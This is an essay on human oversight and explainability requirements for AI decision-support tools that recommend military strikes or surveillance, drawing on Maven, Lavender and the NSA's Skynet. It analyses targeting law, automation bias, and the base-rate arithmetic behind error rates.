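# Human oversight and explainability requirements for AI tools that recommend force or surveillance in national security

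## What the tools recommend and where a person decides

Armed forces and security agencies collect more drone video, intercepted calls and travel records than their analysts can examine, so they use decision-support tools, software that sorts and analyses the data and proposes an assessment or an action while the formal decision stays with a person. A tool might assess that a vehicle in a satellite image is a missile launcher and propose that a particular aircraft bomb it, or it might propose closer surveillance of a phone's owner. Before anyone acts on a proposal, it should go through human review, in which an analyst, operator, lawyer or commander (the reviewer) examines it and has the power to reject it.

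Militaries had such tools long before machine learning. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand. Most current tools learn patterns from large datasets instead, so nobody wrote the rule that turned a given image into a given label. This led to the demand for explanations, meaning information a person receives about why a tool produced a particular output.

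*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) divides the tools into those that describe what is there, those that predict what will happen and those that prescribe what to do. Prescriptions are the hardest to check. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point at an expert panel reported in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). Far fewer people can catch a mistake before it takes effect when software selects an action than when it detects an object.

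### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes these weapons from decision-support tools by how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. A decision-support tool can make the same false-positive error, but the civilian is harmed only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Safety with these tools therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

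The human role is usually described by where a person stands in relation to a loop of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system proceeds only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it proceeds by itself and nobody is in a position to intervene.

These labels describe an arrangement that can change while the machine stays the same. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which detects and selects targets. An operator decides whether to engage them in manual mode, but the system engages them independently in auto-fire mode. Newer software can be adjusted in the same way. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the data company Palantir that a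 person can approve a target and the software can then connect sensor to weapon. In one example, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. A Palantir executive said that a human remains in the loop and that the military decides how much to automate.

Habit also blurs the line, even when the settings stay the same. A reviewer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds meets the definition of a human in the loop, but the outcome would be the same without the reviewer. Blanchard and Bruun call this person a "passive approver" and link the danger to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise hold that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement.

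Many governments and campaigners ask for something stronger, "meaningful human control," which means that people keep enough understanding of the use of force, and enough power over it, to be responsible for it. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska, speaking on the panel that Woodcock reports, doubted that the phrase suits decision support. She argued that it invites a yes-or-no answer and implies that a person judges independently of the machine, even though the machine has already shaped what the person sees. Her practical test was time, because a user with five hours to decide interacts with a tool quite differently from a user with one hour. That seems right, and it means that we can learn very little from the name of an arrangement without knowing how long the reviewer had and what the reviewer could see.

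### What current systems do

Object detection is the most established function. A model trained on labelled images finds vehicles, aircraft or buildings in satellite pictures and drone video. Other models transcribe and translate intercepted speech, or match faces. Some score people. Israel's Lavender, for example, reportedly ranks individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Ranking tools order targets by priority, or order the weapons available against them. Large language models summarise intelligence, answer questions about it in ordinary prose and draft possible courses of action. Wood and colleagues insist on distinguishing these functions because they fail differently. A face-matching system may confuse people who look alike, and a speech system may flag a harmless local expression absent from its training data.

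The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Defense Department, puts most of these functions on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to get through a backlog of drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets, which appear on the map in yellow boxes; blue boxes, as Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the display, mark places that forces must not strike. A user can select a detection, ask which aircraft or other weapons are near, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Palantir's documentation lists six baseline capabilities:

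- battlespace management
- target management
- AI-enabled planning and execution
- computer-vision detections
- machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies
- generative AI

Accounts differ on what the language models in Maven do. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate the other modules and does not recommend targets. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features showed an assistant doing this. Both accounts can be true, but a model that gives a commander three options has already limited the commander's choices, even if no model picked a target.

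Maven's use has grown quickly. Every US regional command had it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes one Pentagon official who said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. It quotes another who credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In November, the Pentagon would not confirm who directs the programme, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

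The main attraction of these tools is speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes exercises in which an army corps using Maven matched the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigour, but the productivity figures it cites measure output and staffing, not how many of the targets were correct.

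### A strike recommendation, stage by stage

Targeting is the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. Doctrines divide this process differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support tools can contribute to all four.

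A commander wants options against a rocket unit near a town. Staff first gather intelligence by assigning a drone to film the outskirts and requesting intercepts of the unit's phones. The officer who manages the sensors can refuse or redirect the search, but there is no target to reject yet.

Next the software combines three signals into a single record. A vision model has labeled a truck in a walled yard as a rocket launcher, with a confidence of 0.87. A phone linked to the unit was near the yard on three nights, and a military database lists the yard as an army store. The tool then proposes the yard as a target. An imagery analyst can stop the process here by rejecting the label, since the long tube on the truck might belong to a drilling rig. Another analyst might open the database entry and notice that it is six years old. But someone who reads only the combined record sees only that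 the three signals agree.

If the analysts are satisfied, they nominate the yard. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, it goes on a candidate list of unvalidated entities. Validation can move it to the joint target list or to a restricted list, and staff can consider it for the list of targets nominated for attack only after that. The staff who vet and validate it can send it back at each step. The doctrine warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

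Legal and collateral-damage review follows. Collateral damage estimation approximates the unintended deaths, injuries and destruction that an attack may cause. A sample target card from the military-law society ISMLLW (2018) shows how brief the result can be. For an attack on a headquarters, the card gives the weapon, the desired effect, the highest collateral-damage level with what appear to be casualty estimates of 250 by day and 12 by night, and the instruction to attack only at night. It names the types of intelligence behind the target, human sources and intercepted signals, but none of the individual reports. For the yard, the estimate depends on whether families sleep in the adjoining buildings. The lawyer can object, and the staff who prepare the estimate can ask for a smaller weapon or another look. But in journalist Shashank Joshi's account of US planning, cited by Defense One,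 the lawyer informs the commander, who decides.

The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, may approve, refuse or postpone the strike. How long the decision takes depends on the kind of targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls targeting deliberate when there is time to put the target into a plan, and dynamic when the target appears too late for that. If the truck's engine is running, a review that might have taken an afternoon has to be finished in minutes.

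During the strike, the pilot or drone operator can abort on seeing children in the yard or finding the truck gone, but usually nobody can once the weapon has left the aircraft. In the last stage, assessment, analysts study images of the damage, often with software that helps to estimate it. This comes too late for the people in the yard, but an analyst who recognises a drilling rig in the wreckage can still halt other strikes that depend on the same database or the same faulty label.

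There are many chances to stop this recommendation, but their number slightly overstates the protection they provide. If the validator, the lawyer and the commander all work from the same fused record, they have checked one piece of evidence three times. Each of them can also reject only what the tool has put forward. If a clinic is missing from the database, nobody sees it on their screen, and no stage of approval prompts anyone to ask about it.

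### A surveillance recommendation

The best-documented real example of the surveillance case is Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary of press reports and leaked documents, it took metadata on contacts and locations from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored people by how closely their routines resembled those of couriers for terrorist organisations. The scores informed drone strikes and counter-terrorism operations, probably as one source among several.

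Suppose a security service holds such records for five million subscribers. Officials, and in some systems a court, had to authorise the bulk collection and could have refused it or limited its use. A model scores every subscriber from 0 to 100, and a manager decides that analysts will see everyone above 90. The manager can raise the threshold or switch the model off, and the choice affects thousands of people whom nobody has considered individually.

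One woman scores 94. She changes SIM cards often, visits border towns and turns her phone off for hours. An analyst who checks customs records may learn that she is a freight broker and close the file. If the analyst is still suspicious, the service can seek the warrant it needs to read her messages, or nominate her for a watchlist so that she is questioned whenever she travels. The service's lawyer can decline to apply for the warrant, a supervisor can decline to sign the application, and a judge can refuse it or ask for more evidence. A second official can reject the watchlist entry, but no judge sees it. At the airport, a border officer can wave her through, though the screen may show only that she is on the list. A warrant expires, and a judge can refuse to renew it, but the watchlist entry stays until someone reviews it, and it leaves no physical damage, as a strike would, to prompt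 a review.

### Four meanings of "explainability"

People who ask for explainable tools may want any of four things, and a system can supply one without the others.

Understanding the model means knowing what data its developers trained it on, what it generally responds to and where it fails. Testers and buyers need this knowledge most, but reviewers need some of it too. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the panel in Woodcock's report that users have to know a system's limits to question its outputs. In the case of the yard, it would help to know whether the vision model's training data included any images of drilling rigs.

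To give a reason for a single output, the tool might highlight the part of the truck's image that led to the label "launcher", or list the habits that raised the freight broker's score. Such a reason is useful only if it reports what actually drove the output, a property called faithfulness. It also has to be short. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, warned the same panel that a user who cannot explain how the system reached its result may follow it blindly, and that a user with too much information has no time to consider it.

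A source trail links a recommendation to the data behind it, with their origin and date, and can be provided without examining the model's internal workings. For the yard, it would show that the database entry was six years old. An outdated record of this kind apparently preceded the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

A record for later inquiry shows which version of the tool ran, what it displayed, who looked at it and for how long, and what they decided. It does not help the reviewer at the time, but investigators and courts need it. Without such a record, harm can occur that nobody can properly be made to explain or answer for, which is called an accountability gap.

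A simple scoring formula that its developer fully understands could still lead police to the wrong house because the address on file was out of date. If an opaque vision model comes with a complete source trail, a reviewer with 72 seconds could at least open the original image and read the date.

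## Why force needs a reason a commander can assess

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people. Before approving a strike on the walled yard, a commander must judge that it is lawful, and a vision model's score of 0.87 for "rocket launcher" is at most one piece of evidence for that judgement. The main rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never ratified it, but both accept that customary law binds them to its core rules.

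None of these rules mentions software or explanations, so the legal case for explanations is an inference. The rules require a commander to reach conclusions that depend on facts, and a score or label alone leaves out most of those facts.

### What a commander has to know

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The label "rocket launcher" helps a commander judge what the truck is, but the commander also has to know whether the army still uses the yard and what a strike on it would achieve today.

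Article 51 sets a different test for people. It protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as they do. To strike a man whom a tool has rated a likely fighter, a commander must know which group the man belongs to or what he is doing. A high rating may rest on daily calls to a known fighter, but the fighter's brother or doctor might make those calls too. A label that was once accurate can also be out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns that autonomous weapons endanger combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering, whom the law protects. A commander who acts on a label could also strike a wounded man if the data behind it predate his injury.

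If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. The Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt ends, and the United Kingdom declared on ratifying it that only substantial doubt counts. So a commander has to know how much doubt remains and where it comes from. A tool's confidence score generally measures how closely an image matches examples in the training data, so it doesn't by itself measure that doubt. If a tool labels a truck a launcher with a score of 0.87, this means that 87 in 100 such trucks are launchers only if testers have confirmed that rate on similar trucks. The score also excludes doubt arising from facts the tool never received, such as a drilling company's lease on the yard where the truck is parked.

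Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. A commander therefore has to know what staff have checked and what they could still check in the time available, but a score alone gives them nothing to check.

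The word "feasible" allows for urgency, but the source of the urgency matters. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. On that view, 72 seconds per decision is easier to defend when a launcher is about to fire than when headquarters has set a quota.

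The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. To apply it, the commander has to know who is likely to be nearby, how reliable that estimate is, and what the strike would gain. An estimate of "four civilian deaths" gives the expected harm but not the military advantage, and it may depend on the neighbouring families being out at work.

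*Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), by Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, discusses the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval. Various militaries have used such values. The cutoff determines who must approve a strike, but Dorsey worries that commanders will also take a number below it as a sign that the strike is lawful, instead of comparing the expected civilian deaths with the target's military value. Two deaths could be excessive if the target is a nearly worthless truck. Dorsey adds that commanders may anchor on the first casualty estimate they see and adjust it too little when new information arrives. Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), extends the argument to computational models generally.

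Lawyers assess all these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. Dorsey describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in good faith, under similar conditions and with the information known at the time. An attack does not become unlawful merely because that information later proves wrong. But Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that legality also depends on what the commander should have known.

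Woodcock and Dorsey give the example of the strike on the school in Minab, which killed at least 157 people. Intelligence analysts had reportedly raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier, but nobody updated the database. If those reports are right, the organisation had the knowledge the commander needed. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that fast, software-driven operations will lower the standard for a reasonable decision, because commanders may come to accept skipped checks as normal. Whether an unreasonable decision is also a crime is a separate question.

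Military leaders are also professionally expected to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public, according to doctrine cited in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, an Australian defence article published by The Forge. A commander who cannot account for a tool's conclusion will struggle to justify a decision based on it.

### How the Red Cross and two legal scholars apply the rules

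The ICRC, which has a mandate to promote and develop international humanitarian law, accepts decision-support tools as long as people make the legal decisions. In April 2025, its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* noted that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and suggested that software could also track civilian populations or recognise protective emblems. But the ICRC said that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful, and it described someone who attacks solely on a tool's output as a "human rubber stamp".

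The ICRC recommends that users be able to understand how inputs led to an output, how much weight the tool gave to different data, and how current the data are. Developers should retest a tool whenever its function or intended use changes, and tell users about the limits of the testing. Armed forces should use a tool only for tasks and settings in which testers have rigorously examined it. The ICRC presents the need for human legal judgement as existing law, but it calls these measures "preliminary recommendations", so a tool that lacks one of them is not unlawful for that reason alone.

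The ICRC comes closest to stating a legal test in its comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* concludes that relying on a single output to decide whether something is a military objective is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess all available information. It proposes checking the output against another source. Zhou and Greipl, a Red Cross legal adviser and a Geneva Academy researcher, propose the same check and urge particular caution with tools that recommend actions or predict how dangerous someone is.

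In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), Dorsey and Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, dispute the assumption that a tool is harmless because a person reviews its output. They examine Israel's reported use of AI decision-support systems since October 2023 and argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, the stages where much of the verification should happen. People who join the process only after a nomination may have little chance to take the precautions for which the law holds them responsible. In a submission to the United Nations that the Asser Institute hosts, Dorsey, Bo and two colleagues call human control over these tools "frequently superficial".

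"Frequently" is hard to substantiate because armed forces publish little about how their reviewers work, and Dorsey and Bo's case study depends on reports about one military. Their point about timing holds regardless of the frequency, since a person cannot verify a target without information other than the nomination.

### The moral argument and an objection

Some critics think a lawful strike can still wrong the person it kills. They argue that each person has a claim not to be killed, which only a good enough reason concerning that person can override. On this view, a statistical score becomes such a reason only when somebody understands what it is based on and judges it sufficient. Someone who approves the strike without doing so disregards the target's claim.

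*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an ICRC blog post about autonomous weapons, argues that the human who authorises a killing by these weapons never has to "look the killing in the eye", and that talk of acceptable risk can obscure what people are deciding. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026), written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes extend the concern to AI that supports human decisions. They appeal to human dignity and want rules that stop AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.

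A person who looks at the target may also find a reason for mercy. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) recalls the "naked soldier" of military ethics, an enemy in someone's sights while he is bathing or enjoying the sun. A targeting system could correctly classify him as a combatant but fail to detect what might make a human hesitate.

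In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood objects that people do not apply the principle consistently. Missile-defence systems can shoot down fast, crewed aircraft without a human decision on each engagement, yet they attract little protest. Wood concludes that delegating lethal decisions to machines cannot be the essential wrong. Artillery raises a similar difficulty, because gunners may lawfully shell an enemy position without knowing anything about the individual soldiers in it. A civilian whom an attacker might kill by mistake would presumably prefer the more accurate method, whether or not anyone reflected on the reasons.

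This objection defeats the claim that every killing in war requires someone to consider the individual, but it works less well against tools that single people out. The gunners' justification is that soldiers occupy the position, which the gunners can assess. When software names a man because of his phone calls and movements, the whole justification is a claim about him, and nobody has that justification unless someone has assessed the claim. In such cases the moral argument requires much the same thing as the duty to verify.

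### The case for testing instead of explanation

Wood thinks explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design and repair a system. A soldier in combat needs to predict what the system will do, which means knowing the conditions in which it works or fails. Armed forces already teach soldiers this about other equipment without training them to design it. People who launch anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, do not need explanations so long as they know how the missiles behave.

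Wood compares opaque AI to a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time knows when it is reliable and when it may misbehave. An animal psychologist might know more about what motivates dogs and still predict this one less accurately. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but telling a stranger that it sniffs faster when it has found food would not help much, because the stranger does not know how fast it usually sniffs. A machine's explanation may be equally useless to someone without experience of that machine.

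Experienced soldiers often cannot say exactly how they knew something was wrong, and their commanders act on the warning anyway. If a scout's record of good judgement justifies that trust, it is hard to see why an opaque machine's record of good performance should count for nothing.

Explanations may even do harm. One short enough to read in combat can omit the factor that caused an error. Wood also fears that a readable explanation will lead commanders to assume that anyone with general training can operate the system, or that developers will treat explainability as a "check box" for approval. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adds that a model with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as one without them.

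Wood uses the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication. Explaining the system's algorithms would not have fixed any of these problems.

The argument against requiring reasons is strongest when put in terms of lives. Suppose a well-tested tool gives no reasons and is wrong about 2 targets in 100, while analysts who give careful reasons are wrong about 8. A commander who insists on reasons would accept six more wrongful strikes in every 100.

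Wood and Rebera hold that commanders should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters and they understand its limits. They describe judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander facing several threats at once might reasonably hand part of the intelligence analysis to an opaque tool so that they can think properly about the remaining decisions.

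### What an average error rate leaves open

A common objection to relying on a tool's error rate is that the rate describes a set of test cases, while the commander must make a legal judgment about a particular person or building. Even if a tool is right 98 times in 100, the commander does not know whether it is wrong about the man on the screen. There may be visible evidence of a mistake, such as a medical armband. Article 57 requires the commander to look for such evidence if feasible, however accurate the tool is on average.

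Taken too far, this reply would rule out almost all evidence, because evidence about a particular case also depends on general reliability. A commander believes an informant partly because the informant has been right before, and trusts a laser rangefinder without an explanation of each reading. The law does not require certainty either. An average from tests can therefore support a conclusion about an individual case, provided the case resembles those tested and the commander has no sign that it is exceptional.

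Both conditions are difficult to meet in war. The ICRC notes that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate, and that enemies change their behaviour to deceive these systems. According to Human Rights Watch, a system's opacity further limits what tests can establish. Testers can easily confirm the distance a rangefinder measures. It is harder to confirm whether a man is a fighter, and the attackers may never learn this after a strike, so errors may go unrecorded. Woodcock and Dorsey also point out, in response to claims that AI outperforms people, that the outcome comes from people and software working together. A tool's error rate when tested alone does not show how often a hurried reviewer will err when using it.

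Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if that means missing real targets. A force that lowers the threshold to generate more targets does not meet that assumption, and its old test results no longer apply.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Most of Wood's objections concern explanations of how a model reasons, but the commander's duty is to verify the target. A commander can often do that with a record of the sources behind the recommendation. In one of Wood and Rebera's own examples, an opaque tool flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a reviewer catches the mistake by watching the footage, without learning why the tool made it.

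The Vincennes case supports the same distinction. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Wood is right that explaining the algorithm would not have helped, though a clear view of the altitude data might have.

Testing is the better basis for deciding whether to field a tool and for which tasks, and commanders need the results to know how much to rely on an output. Testing cannot replace evidence about the target when that evidence is available. The case for explaining a model's internal reasoning to a commander is weaker and depends on whether such explanations are accurate and help people catch errors.

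### One recommendation on three screens

Suppose the commander's screen shows only "Rocket launcher, 0.87. Strike recommended." A reasonable commander may send a drone to take a closer look at the yard. Approving the strike on this basis would be very hard to defend, because the commander does not know what the number measures, whether the yard is in military use or who lives next door, and has not tried to find out.

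Another screen shows the same recommendation and reports that 95 per cent of the tool's "launcher" labels were correct in testing. That figure is useful, but it depends on how common launchers were in the test. Suppose testers used 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other trucks, and the tool labelled 900 of the launchers and 50 of the other trucks as launchers. About 95 per cent of those 950 labels would be correct.

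Now the army runs the tool over a district with 10,000 trucks, of which 100 are launchers. At the same rates, the tool flags 90 launchers and 495 other trucks, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are right.

The commander would need to know which of these situations the yard resembles. If the tests closely matched the district, the result would be strong evidence that the truck is a launcher, but it would provide no information about the neighbouring families or the value of the strike. If nobody can say how the testers chose their trucks, a reasonable commander should treat the 95 per cent as describing only the test and ask for more evidence.

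The last screen shows the score with its dated sources. The image is from this morning. The phone's location on the three nights is accurate only to within 300 metres, and several houses are within that range. The database entry for the yard is six years old. A former US intelligence analyst cited by Woodcock and Dorsey says American rules require staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, so by that standard the entry has expired.

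This commander has grounds for suspicion and can also see why doubt remains. The phone may belong to someone in a nearby house, the army may have sold the yard, and the long tube on the truck could be part of a drilling rig. The commander can check these possibilities by enlarging the image, looking for a newer ownership record for the yard, and keeping the drone overhead until somebody approaches the truck. If the drone then films soldiers loading rockets, the commander can reasonably conclude that the truck is a military objective without knowing how the vision model works. Proportionality still depends on who is in the adjoining buildings.

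If the drone instead films the crew preparing to fire at a town, there may be no time to trace the phone or update the database. Fewer precautions are then feasible, and a reasonable commander may act on the video alone. If the truck is sitting in the yard with its engine off, the commander has more time, and an unresolved doubt about the tube is a reason to wait.

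## Why surveillance needs a reason a reviewer or court can check

A security service that is unsure whether the freight broker is a courier can't simply watch her more closely to find out, because that surveillance is the intrusion it has to justify. A military commander can keep a drone over the truck in the yard until it is clear whether the truck is a launcher. The service usually has more time than the commander, and its mistakes rarely kill anyone. But one model can score millions of people, most of whom will never learn of it, so the service can make many mistakes that nobody outside it notices.

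### What a state has to show

Legal systems that limit surveillance word their tests differently, but most require some form of individual suspicion, necessity, proportionality and a remedy.

Individual suspicion means that officials can point to facts connecting a particular person with a crime or a threat. American police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly in the street and "probable cause", a higher standard, for most search warrants. Neither standard is defined by a fixed percentage. Before treating the broker's score of 94 as a ground for suspicion, a judge would want to know how many people with such scores turned out to be couriers, and which of the broker's habits raised her score. If it rose because she changes SIM cards and visits border towns, the judge can ask who else does that. Many traders do, and so do people with relatives across the border.

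An intrusion is necessary only if the service can't achieve its aim by milder means. The score doesn't show whether milder means would work. An analyst could check customs records before asking to read the broker's messages, and a judge could ask why the analyst hasn't. But both need to know what the suspicion is based on. Customs records might explain her trips to the border but would not explain calls to a known bomb-maker.

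Proportionality requires officials to weigh the seriousness of the intrusion against the importance of the aim. When a model scores a whole population, the intrusion affects everyone the model wrongly flags and arguably everyone it scores. An official who handles one file at a time cannot see the total intrusion, so someone has to work it out using the model's error rates.

A remedy means that the person can challenge the measure before a court or another independent body, even if only afterwards. Secrecy often prevents this. If the broker does get to court but the service can produce only the number 94, the judge cannot tell whether the model responded to the broker's travel, the district she lives in or a mistake in the phone company's records.

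### The arithmetic of Skynet

How much suspicion a flag supports depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait the tool looks for. With 100 launchers among 10,000 trucks, a tool that did well in testing was wrong about most of the trucks it flagged. Couriers for terrorist groups are much rarer than that, so an equally accurate tool would be wrong about an even larger share of the people it flagged.

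The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces top-secret slides from June 2012 in which a team at the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes an experiment. The team started with a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership and looked for other phones that were used in a similar way. It used 80 features of phone records, such as how often a phone moved between cell towers, and scanned about 55 million "selectors" seen in Pakistan, each a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card. One person may have several SIM cards and a family may share one, so 55 million is not a count of phone users, though it is often described that way.

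To test the method, the team took seven selectors belonging to known couriers and set each aside in turn. It trained a classifier on the other six and a large random sample of Pakistani selectors, then checked whether the classifier could find the missing one. The team assumed that everyone in the random sample was innocent. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With the threshold set so that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 180 in every 100,000 random selectors. The team then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-positive rate fell to 8 in 100,000.

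Applied to the whole population, these rates give:

- 55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 innocent selectors flagged
- 55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 innocent selectors flagged

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure of 99,000 for the higher rate.

The chance that a flagged selector belongs to a courier also depends on how many couriers there are, which the slides do not give. Suppose there are 1,000 courier selectors among the 55 million. The classifier misses half of them and flags 500. At the higher rate, the chance is 500 ÷ (500 + 99,000), or about 0.5 per cent. At the lower rate it is 500 ÷ (500 + 4,400), or about 10 per cent. Other assumptions give very different answers:

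| Courier selectors assumed | Couriers flagged | Chance a flag is right, at 0.18% | Chance a flag is right, at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 1.1% (1 in 89) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 10% (1 in 10) |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% (1 in 21) | 53% (about 1 in 2) |

A false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent means that the classifier flags 0.18 per cent of innocent selectors. An official could easily mistake this for the chance that a given flag is wrong. If there are 1,000 courier selectors, 99.5 per cent of the flags fall on innocent selectors.

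The test figures are also unreliable because they rest on only seven known selectors, so "missing half" can only mean missing three or four. If the classifier found four, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 18 to 90 per cent. SC Magazine reports that the statistician Patrick Ball considered the random forest a good algorithm but thought the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

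The lower rate deserves particular caution because the team kept the additional training examples only if they had "interesting" travel patterns, so it partly chose the behaviour that the classifier then learned to find. The additional data also worsened the mean reciprocal rank, which measures how close to the top of the list the known couriers appear. It fell from about 1/10 to 1/14, according to the results table in the ACLU's copy of the slides.

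### What the slides do not show about use

The slides do not show that anyone acted on 99,000 flags, or on 4,400. They also do not show what happened to any person after a high score. The 50 per cent miss rate was a convenient point for comparing classifiers, and no slide presents it as an operational threshold.

The team found that 21 of its 500 highest-scoring selectors were already "tasked", meaning that the agency was collecting their communications. A random choice of 500 would be expected to include 0.64. The team took this as a sign that it was on the right track, but called its results preliminary. The overlap is weak evidence of accuracy, because tasking shows that an analyst had already suspected someone, not that the person is a courier.

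Among selectors that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score belonged to a man the team identified as probably a journalist for Al Jazeera. The slide also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militants will travel and make calls much as their couriers do. A list of the habits behind his score could have explained the model's output accurately and still misled an analyst who did not know his occupation.

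A second Skynet deck, published by The Intercept, lists some of the behaviour the programme looked for, including repeatedly visiting locations of interest, using a phone only to receive calls, and frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets or turning phones off. The design it describes also gave people a role, with analysts and then senior analysts promoting results at a triage stage.

SC Magazine concluded that the claim that the algorithm was killing thousands of innocent people was probably false. Popular Science pointed out that outsiders do not know whether the agency later refined, abandoned or kept using the method. Press accounts link Skynet to drone strikes, but the 2012 slides do not support that link. The slides do show how an agency could get impressive test results and still have a list made up mostly of innocent people.

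### Sorting people and suspecting them

Agencies have a serious answer to this arithmetic. They say analysts use a score to decide which records to open first, not as a verdict, and that the alternative is to open more records or to open them at random. Software that discards most of the data before a person sees it also spares most people from having a stranger read about their lives.

The Skynet figures support this answer better than critics usually acknowledge. With 1,000 courier selectors among 55 million, an analyst picking at random would find one in every 55,000 attempts, compared with one in every ten from the shorter list. Even the longer list improves the odds by a factor of more than 270. An agency that cannot examine everyone would be foolish to ignore that information.

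A ranked list can be very useful for deciding where to look first and still be a poor reason to suspect anyone on it. The ranking can justify a check that takes little effort and intrudes little. Suppose analysts compare the 4,900 flagged selectors with customs and employment records. If this clears nine in ten of the innocent selectors and wrongly clears one in ten of the couriers, 440 innocent selectors and 450 couriers remain. Each remaining selector then has about an even chance of belonging to a courier, and the file contains facts that a judge can assess.

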